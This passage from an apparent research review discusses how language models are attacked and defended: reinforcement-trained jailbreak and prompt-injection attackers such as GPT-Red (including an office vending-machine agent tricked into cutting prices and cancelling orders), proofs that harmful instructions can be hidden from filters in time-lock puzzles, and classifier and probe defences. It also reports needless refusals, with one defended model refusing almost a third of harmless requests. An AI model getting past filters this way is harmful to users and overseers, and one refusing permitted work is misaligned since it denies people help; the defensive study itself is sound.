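Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve may not hold if someone trains a weak model specifically to attack. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft did this in *Learning to Attack and Defend* using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour so that it repeats that behaviour more often. Their target was GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old when the study came out in June 2026. The table compares two attackers before and after training, with each allowed up to five messages per request.

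| Attacker | Before training, familiar / new set of requests | After training, familiar / new set |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 27.5% / 37.0% | 90.0% / 84.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | 59.1% / 60.0% | 90.0% / 91.0% |

The "familiar" requests came from the same collection as the training requests, but the attackers had not trained on them. Before training, the larger attacker succeeded about twice as often on the familiar requests. After training, the two succeeded equally often on them, and the larger one kept only a small lead on the new set. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested an attacker with just 3 billion parameters that another team had trained, and it succeeded 92.3% and 80.5% of the time.

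Specialised training mattered much more here than general ability. A version of GPT-4o that no longer refused harmful requests succeeded less than 12% of the time under the same five-message limit, even though GPT-4o is far more capable in general than a 7-billion-parameter model.

The capability-gap curve predicts a success rate of at most 13% for the 7-billion-parameter attacker, because the attacker scored 46% on the exam in the earlier study and GPT-4.1 scores above 62%. The attacker exceeded that prediction even before training, so the two studies are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that Panfilov and colleagues gave every target an extra safety instruction. But the gain from training, 47 to 63 percentage points, was measured within a single study.

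These attackers resemble the Go adversary that beats KataGo but loses to novices. Both practised against a target that did not change, and both learned to beat it without becoming better than it in general. But the small language models could already write fluently and knew a great deal when they started, whereas the Go adversary started from random parameters. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, also helped them by scoring their attempts during training.

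The five-message limit does not include the attempts the attackers made during training. Training lets an attacker make most of its attempts in advance and reuse what it learned, as the Go adversary did. A developer might notice so much practice on its own servers, but an attacker could practise on a different model instead. The 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time against three models it had never trained against. All three were smaller than the attacker, so this is weak evidence that such practice would work against a leading model. Panfilov and colleagues mention earlier trained attackers that often did poorly against newer targets.

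Like the Go adversaries, the trained attackers also came to rely on a few similar approaches, which should make each one easier to block once a developer has seen it. A 90% success rate against GPT-4.1 doesn't show how well the same training would work against models with newer defences.

Some models may not need extra training to attack other models, since *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff et al., 2025) found that reasoning models can do this without human help.

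If human testers become less effective, their failure to break a model will be poor evidence that it is secure, because a small trained attacker may still succeed. But developers can train attackers too, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and can do so before releasing a model.

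## Training language models against automated attackers

To make a model resist attacks, developers usually train it on example attacks collected from human testers, other models, or real incidents. Wallace and colleagues argue that these collections are too small, so the model learns their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to different attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

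A fixed collection of attacks also becomes a poor test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's system card (the safety document published with a model), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of a set of known prompt injections. One version of the older GPT-5.5 had also scored 100%, yet GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, reliably broke the company's models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since dropped the test because recent models all score near the maximum.

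OpenAI published its account of GPT-Red in July 2026. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

### How the training loop works

Wallace and colleagues take tasks that OpenAI already uses to teach its models ordinary skills, such as web research, handling email and coding, and add an attacker to them. Each round of training has six steps:

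1. Choose a task and a defending model.
2. Choose one place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack, such as getting the defender to delete files or send out simulated private data.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, see what the defender does and revise. The attacker then submits one final version, and only that version counts.
4. Check that the attack obeys the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
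5. Run the defender with the attack in place. Reward the attacker if it reaches its goal, and the defender if it resists the attack and finishes its original task.
6. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The check in the fourth step keeps the practice realistic. Suppose the defender has to summarise a day's email. The attacker may rewrite the body of one message, because any outsider could send such a message, but it may not change the user's request or how the mail program works. Without this rule, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things that no real attacker controls, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that could never happen. In jailbreak tasks, the check also rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation.

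The attacker gets more information than most outsiders would. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. After a test, it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words.

Automated attackers succeed much more often when they can revise their attacks. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as a series in which it could learn from each result. The attacker succeeded more often with the series, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

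### Why the attacker needs several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the Go adversaries did. The defender then gets little practice against anything else. OpenAI addressed this by training the attacker against many models, including some that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. Since no single approach works on all of them, the attacker has to look for each model's weaknesses.

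To check this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted them to individual models. Leagues and response oracles also use a varied population, but mainly to give the defender a wider range of opponents. Here the variety among defenders leads the attacker to use varied methods.

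It also helps if the defenders keep learning. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it learned mainly to beat the defenders it had practised on, and did worse against others. In a smaller experiment where both sides learned, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist an approach, then rose again when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new. This is evidence of real progress, because players who were only cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, would keep losing their ability to beat older opponents.

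The same experiment compared three sources of attacks for training a defender: an untrained attacker that wrote attacks without testing them, an untrained attacker that tested and revised its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Defenders trained on the third source became robust fastest and ended up the most robust.

### How much compute it took

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Training it took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of post-training for one of OpenAI's recent models. Post-training is everything a developer does to shape a model's behaviour after pretraining. OpenAI does not say how much compute it used, but calls this the largest safety-training run that any developer has documented.

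OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks alongside its other training tasks. Wallace and colleagues do not say how much compute this training used, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the ratio of attack compute to defence compute. This resembles the nine rounds of training in Go, where producing the attacks used most of the defender's extra compute. OpenAI can at least reuse one attacker for several models, which spreads the attacker's compute across them.

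Searching for jailbreaks took additional compute. OpenAI says in the original GPT-5.6 system card that it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 29,000 days on one A100, more than KataGo's whole training took on the slower V100.

An outsider probably could not afford to copy GPT-Red. But the 7-billion-parameter attacker beat GPT-4.1, which shows that a much smaller model can be effective against at least some targets. We therefore cannot infer from the size of OpenAI's training run how large a run an outsider would need.

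### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the filters and other safeguards it has in real use. Some tests were closer to the model's training than others.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections from GPT-Red | Individual attacks | 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A class of direct attack that an early GPT-Red discovered | Individual attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
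| Indirect injections kept out of training | The strongest attacks, some datasets, and all coding-agent tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in a copy of a 2025 public contest | Scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same contest | Attacks written by people | Resisted all of them, after correction of one scoring error |

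The third row describes the hardest test. In one part, the researchers measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each main type of task and the whole area of coding agents. The 50% and 89% are the lowest and highest results across these sets, not scores from before and after training. Scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100%, but nearly half the attacks still succeeded on the lowest-scoring set.

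This matters more to an attacker than the average of under 4%, because that average includes all of GPT-Red's weak attempts, whereas a real attacker would reuse the attacks that work best.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red reports that it also outperformed human testers in the copied contest, finding a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with their 13%. Some of this lead comes from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it had to write a single attack without testing, and did much better once it could query the target. Training as an attacker added to the lead. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the rest.

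The researchers point out that people might still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell with each new model in the same exercise, which is the better evidence of progress. Its success rates of 84% and under 4% can't be compared directly to show the effect of training, because the first is the share of scenarios where at least one attack worked and the second is the share of individual attempts that worked.

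GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of it, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

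### Testing with a retrained attacker

GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested against GPT-Red. In Go, defended programs easily passed the equivalent test but then often lost to retrained adversaries. Without retraining the adversaries, researchers would have thought the programs were nearly secure.

OpenAI's test was harder than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks based on the answers. But GPT-Red had learned which attacks to try by training against models no later than GPT-5.5. The Go adversaries could also react to their victim's moves during a game, but they still needed retraining before they could win again.

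Wallace and colleagues do not report retraining an attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI could do this by freezing the model, continuing to train GPT-Red against it and recording the success rate as the attacker used more compute. If success rose from 4% to 50% after GPT-Red had used another 1% of its original training compute, the 4% figure would have measured how unfamiliar GPT-5.6 was to its attacker. If success stayed below 10% after GPT-Red's training compute had doubled, that would be strong evidence that GPT-5.6 is hard to attack. This test would measure a version of training-compute robustness for language models and directly address the cost claim.

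A retrained attacker could plausibly find successful attacks. In the smaller experiment, the attacker repeatedly became effective again after the defender learned to resist it. OpenAI also expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, whose attacks can then strengthen the next model. Neither the experiment nor OpenAI's expectation shows how much compute the attacker would need.

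This test, with a retrained GPT-Red, would overestimate what real attackers could do, because they can reach GPT-5.6 only through OpenAI's service, where the company can notice suspicious activity and change the model. OpenAI is still in the best position to run the test, because it already has the model, the attacker and the compute.

### Later models and outside tests

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against the Terra version and 2.94% against the Luna version. Luna is smaller than Sol, so the larger model was not more robust here, although the differences are slight.

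OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement. OpenAI had continued to train with GPT-Red's method, and it had the security firm Gray Swan test the model on 1,810 attacks from public contests.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

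GPT-Red's success rate fell 18-fold between the two models, while the outside attacks' rate fell about threefold. The difference in the number of attempts explains only a little of this gap. If attempts were independent, GPT-Red's rates would correspond to 44% and 3% over 15 attempts, which is still a 14-fold fall. The most likely explanation is that Astra improved most against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Gray Swan also used selected attacks, which may be unusually hard to stop. On the other hand, Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, which should have helped Astra resist them.

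Gray Swan's figures are useful because the attacks came from outside OpenAI, but the set of attacks was fixed. The contests ended in April 2026, before either model's release, so attackers could not have adapted their attacks to the finished versions.

The gains vary between models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, a model of the same generation as Astra. Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, as Astra did, but 2.87% of indirect injections succeeded, about 14 times Astra's rate if OpenAI used the same test for both.

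Resistance to jailbreaks also improved later than resistance to prompt injections. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that develop over a long conversation. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-message jailbreaks about as well as its predecessors, though OpenAI warned that these results were only a rough guide. Astra did better in a similar test, in which the attackers could adapt during the conversation and were quite different from those used in training. Half the jailbreaks in a separate test, which used a fixed set, came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Both tests are good checks of whether protection extends to unfamiliar attackers, but OpenAI does not report retraining those attackers against Astra either.

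Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks. In Anthropic's figures, reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without these safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. The rate without safeguards was 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI tested different scenarios, so their results cannot show which company's models are more robust.

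A new model can also lose protection that an earlier one had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside check of a model that OpenAI released in November. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although an early version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault might not have reached users even without the fix. OpenAI evidently fixed the fault quickly once it was found, but a developer has to repeat the search for every new model.

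### Joint training in small models

Researchers outside OpenAI can examine joint training more closely in small open models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, using Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters in one experiment and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion in another. Each run took at most 48 hours on 16 processors.

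The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender should answer harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with safe, related information. Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker's reward were simply the opposite of the defender's, as in Go, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe one.

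Both models also lose reward for moving too far from their original behaviour, much as DeepNash's players did for moving away from a reference strategy. The researchers show that the game then has a single equilibrium if each player can choose its response to every possible input separately. As with DeepNash, a neural network may not find this equilibrium.

The table gives attack success rates before and after training, against attacks that could adapt to the finished defender.

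| Attack | Qwen before / after | Llama before / after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% / 7.2% | 42.5% / 9.1% |
| TAP (a branching search for rewordings) | 48.8% / 10.0% | 49.0% / 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% / 25.3% | 42.8% / 24.4% |
| The jointly trained attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% / 11.3% | 34.4% / 9.7% |

Training helped least against GCG, which produces strings of meaningless text, unlike the readable attacks the defenders had trained on. The first three methods search for a new attack on the finished model but do not learn from one request to the next. The fourth is the attacker the defender trained against. As with GPT-5.6, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the finished model.

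To measure how much the attacker's training had contributed, they repeated the Qwen experiment with an attacker that learned only to write in the correct format, and tested both defenders on three fixed sets of jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 5.1%, 16.6% and 15.0% of the time against the defender trained with this attacker, compared with 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3% against the defender whose attacker had also learned to attack better. Training the attacker therefore helped, but less than some other choices did. For example, the same rates rose to 14.1%, 30.8% and 20.7% when the automated judge scored each response separately instead of picking the better of two. Fixed sets may understate the benefit of a trained attacker, whose main purpose is to prepare the defender for attacks that nobody has collected.

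### The cost in needless refusals

A model can resist more jailbreaks simply by refusing more requests. Similarly, a model could learn to resist prompt injection by ignoring all instructions in documents, but it would be less useful because it couldn't follow a setup guide when a user asked it to.

When OpenAI announced GPT-Red, it said it had tested GPT-5.6 for needless refusals and found its ordinary abilities unaffected, but it published no figures. The claim is plausible because defenders were rewarded for finishing their tasks. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while handling harmful ones more safely.

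The figures in the study of small models differ greatly between the two models. The first two columns come from the WildJailbreak benchmark, and the third comes from a second set of harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed, before / after | Harmless requests answered, before / after | Same, on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 69.6% / 8.5% | 100% / 94.4% | 82.4% / 81.2% |
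| Llama | 58.6% / 6.4% | 98.8% / 69.9% | 84.4% / 88.0% |

The two models became about equally resistant, but Llama now refused almost a third of harmless requests on the first benchmark, even though its attacker had been rewarded for causing such refusals, which should have taught Llama to avoid them. On the second benchmark, Llama answered slightly more requests than before. A developer who reported only the second result could say that the defence had not made the model less helpful.

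General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 69.3% to 69.1%, and Qwen's stayed at 71.8%. Such exams contain few requests that sound harmful, so they are poor at detecting needless refusals.

### Contests between attack and defence programs

In two other experiments, language models wrote attack and defence programs instead of training on attacks, so it is easier to see what each side changed.

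In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) used a game in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a small language model. The game has seven levels of defence, with filters on the request, the answer or both. A language model wrote hundreds of attack programs, building on the results of earlier ones. The programs broke the first six levels but never the seventh, which combines the filters from the levels below.

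The researchers then picked 18 successful attackers and had a model write new defences, which also had to answer innocent questions correctly. Within ten attempts, the model produced defences that stopped all 18. A simpler method that gave the model no feedback on how its defences performed did the same. Dharna and colleagues conclude that defending appears easier than attacking in this game, and suggest that fixing a known weakness is easier for a model than discovering a new one.

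The comparison favours the defender, because the 18 attackers never changed. As in Go, blocking a known attack took little effort. The seventh level is better evidence for the defence, since the attack programs were written with that level among their targets and still failed. However, no one knows whether a stronger model or a longer search would have succeeded.

In Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues' *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers could respond, and the defence did much less well. Coding agents wrote programs to disrupt or protect two simulated robots, a self-driving car and a walking humanoid. In each of eight generations, one defence program faced five attack programs, one at a time. Both sides then saw the opposing code and the results, and revised their programs.

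The car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. In 40 matches it reached the goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times, which counted as a draw, and crashed 6 times. Results changed sharply from one generation to the next. All five matches in the second generation ended in time-outs. The defender then found that several attacks disrupted the car at the same point in its software, and added a backup driver there. The car reached the goal in all five matches of the third generation. In the fourth, an attacker used one of the backup driver's safety checks to switch it off, and the car crashed.

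The humanoid robot had to walk three metres. Researchers first ran each attack without a defence, and 30 of the 40 stopped the robot from reaching its goal. They then ran each of those 30 attacks three times against the defence, and the robot reached its goal in only 11 of the 90 runs. When the defence ran without an attacker, the robot completed every walk.

Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the defences fixed particular failures but did not achieve lasting robustness. Each robot went through only one series of eight generations, so another series might have gone differently. The contest was also uneven, because in each generation five attacking agents had a full working session each, while the defence had one agent with one session. The attackers could specialise, but every repair had to work alongside all the others in a single program.

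## Proofs that attacks exist, and defences that limit what an attack achieves

A defence that fails in an experiment might have succeeded with more training or a better method, so some researchers have tried to prove that attacks will remain possible whatever a developer does. In Go, a strategy without weaknesses provably exists. For language models, several theorems suggest that some attacks will always be possible, but they depend on assumptions that a developer can sometimes change.

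### Rare behaviour and long inputs

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under the bad and good sources. α is the bad source's share before anyone types anything. Safety training may make α tiny but not zero.

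A model bases its next sentence on the text so far, so text that the bad source would be much more likely to write shifts the model towards that source. The proof assumes that each sentence drawn from the bad source typically multiplies the odds in its favour by at least e^β. Suppose α is one in a billion and each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148 (β = 5). The odds in favour of the bad source are then about 1 to 2 after four sentences and 72 to 1 after five.

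The theorem guarantees that some input of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ε at 0.1, that comes to about five sentences in this example. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. So does generating a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and gave its text to the original as input. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

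The assumption about β is the most open to doubt, because it requires the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. The proof also takes the attack's input directly from the bad source, which nobody can extract from a real model, so it limits how long an attack needs to be but not how much work it takes to find. An input of this kind can only make the model as harmful as its own bad source, so it can't supply knowledge the model never learned, such as how to make a particular weapon.

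### Filters that rewrite or block prompts

A developer could leave the model as it is and protect it with a wrapper, a program that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no wrapper can have three properties at once: leaving safe prompts unchanged, making every output safe, and being continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose prompts lie along a line from 0 to 1, and those below 0.6 are safe. The wrapper leaves 0.59, 0.599 and 0.5999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.6 unchanged, which is exactly on the safety limit. Under further conditions, some prompts beyond the limit also remain unsafe. The proof does not apply to a filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one, because such a filter is not continuous.

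*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) does cover filters that block. Its main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it guards and has no access to the model's internals. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

One such puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, to reach 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can reduce the exponent first. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With large primes and a huge t, the solver has to do much more work than the creator.

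In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle and embeds the puzzle in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't have enough time even to detect it. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, as cryptographers generally believe.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that some model can defeat every such filter, and constructs such a model, which looks for hidden instructions and obeys them. The researchers concede that its behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that an outside body that cannot inspect models needs a filter that works for all of them, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals, which the later version of the paper recommends. It applies less to a developer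 who trained the model and can examine it.

A related theorem covers filters on answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the true measure of harm. This assumption is realistic for a business plan whose damage appears years later, but much less so for instructions to make a known weapon, which experts can describe in advance. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, note that correctness and usefulness have no algorithmic definition in general-purpose systems, so their security proofs take the test for a good answer as given.

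### Why robustness may require size

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a more encouraging result about large models. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If L is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much.

Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each described by d numbers, and fits them more closely than the random noise in their labels would normally allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

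L ≥ √(nd / p)

With a million examples and d = 100, a model with a million parameters must have an L of at least 10. That minimum falls to 2 with 25 million parameters and to 1 with 100 million. Fitting the examples smoothly takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit them at all.

The proof starts with a single smooth function. In many high-dimensional spaces, such a function stays close to its average almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L².

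The researchers speculated that robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks trained for robustness on it at the time had at most about a billion. The estimate depends on guesses about how many dimensions photographs really have. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to other kinds of data, including data whose examples depend on one another.

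Under the law, size is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of robustness. Training may still produce a large model that is far from smooth, which fits the mixed effect of size that Howe and colleagues found in undefended classifiers. The law also does not contradict Wolf and colleagues, because a model large enough to be smooth can still contain a bad source.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) looked for a similar effect in 21 language models by giving them worked examples with some of the labels reversed. Among models that could do the task, those with more capacity tolerated more false labels before their accuracy fell below 70%. Models that scored below 70% without any false labels had almost no measured robustness, but this follows from the definition of robustness.

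### An attack that exists may be costly or useless

Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of 20 words, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The attack exists, but there are about 10^94 such sequences, so nobody would find it by guessing blindly. In practice, attacks are much easier to find. Computer Weekly reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for earlier models and several hours for later ones.

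An attack can succeed and still achieve little. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and cannot tell which answers are wrong. If an attack has an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer to each of ten essential questions, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. The researchers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

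People may disagree about how much harm a narrow attack does. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as potentially narrow and not universal, but the government evidently thought the risk serious enough to act.

### Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs

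Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They learn from a large set of examples that another model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway.

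Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by a prototype defence, with prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests.

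The Decoder (2025) reports that in a public test of the system that February, one participant got through all eight levels within six days. By then, participants had together spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. Anthropic also acknowledges that its bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the original design with three successors. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

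| System | Compute, relative to original design | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

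The probe in the last system computes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes. The model has already calculated those numbers, so the probe adds almost no compute. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage.

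Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this last system and found no universal jailbreak. But the counts are too small to show that it is more robust than the system in the row above. If both had the same true rate of vulnerabilities, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time. If its true rate were the same as the original design's, they would do so about 12% of the time. The evidence that the defence needs less compute is much stronger. This matters for the cost claim, because the defence came to need about a twenty-ninth as much compute with no sign that attacking had become easier.

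Determined experts can also do more than the bounty results show. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Some attacks that get past classifiers make the model less capable. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. The difference between the two attacks suggests that others might do less damage, as the researchers acknowledge.

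The main theorem of Ball and colleagues assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, but the probe does. An attacker would have to hide an instruction from a check on the same computation that carries it out. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the attacker will succeed. The result of Wolf and colleagues applies to the model alone, so a classifier may still block a harmful answer that the model produces.

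### How two imperfect layers combine

If two layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both, or 10 in 1,000. Failures are rarely independent, because an attack that is hard for one layer to detect is often hard for the other. In the second case below, each layer still misses 10% overall, but 100 of the 1,000 attacks are hard.

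| | Attacks | Missed by each layer alone | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Shared difficulty: easy attacks | 900 | 9 (1%) | 0.1 |
| Shared difficulty: hard attacks | 100 | 91 (91%) | 83 |

Adding the second layer cuts successful attacks from 100 to 83, instead of to 10. An attacker who learns to use only hard attacks will succeed 83% of the time.

Ball and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 2 on 1,097 known jailbreaks, using it to check both prompts and answers. It let through 34% of the prompts and then 59% to 67% of the resulting answers, depending on the model that wrote them, so 20% to 23% of the jailbreaks passed both checks. If the second check had failed as often as the first, and independently of it, 12% would have passed both. One possible reason for the difference is that the two checks miss some of the same jailbreaks. Checking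 answers is also a different task from checking prompts, and some of the answers may have been harmless.

Layers that work in different ways should share fewer failures. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. They measured this on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, so attackers had no chance to look for inputs that both layers would miss.

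### Limits on queries and closing of accounts

The adversaries in the Go experiments could play a victim whose weights were frozen as often as they liked without anyone noticing. A company that runs its own model can limit how many queries each user sends and close accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers. These measures don't remove any attacks, but they make attacks harder to find.

The UK AI Security Institute has developed an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, but the search for them triggered many flags. The institute concludes that developers need to monitor batches of queries as well as individual ones.

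Suppose an attacker's search needs 10,000 queries, 5% of which set off a flag, and the company closes an account after five flags in a week. The attacker's account will last about 100 queries, a hundredth of the search. An honest user who sends 350 requests a week, with a false alarm rate of 0.05%, will set off one flag about every six weeks on average. If false alarms were independent, this user would lose the account in about one week in a million. But false alarms are not spread evenly across users. A biologist may set off far more than average, so the company needs a way to review such cases before closing accounts.

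These limits cannot protect a model that anyone can download, because the developer never sees the queries. They also cannot undo the harm if the first successful attack gives the attacker everything they wanted.

### Retraining after the first few attacks

A company can also update its defences after new attacks appear. *Rapid Response* (2024) studies a defence that starts from a few examples of a new jailbreak, generates many variations on them and retrains a guard model. This substantially reduced the success of the observed kinds of jailbreak and of some unfamiliar kinds, and the generated variations were important for protecting against the unfamiliar ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

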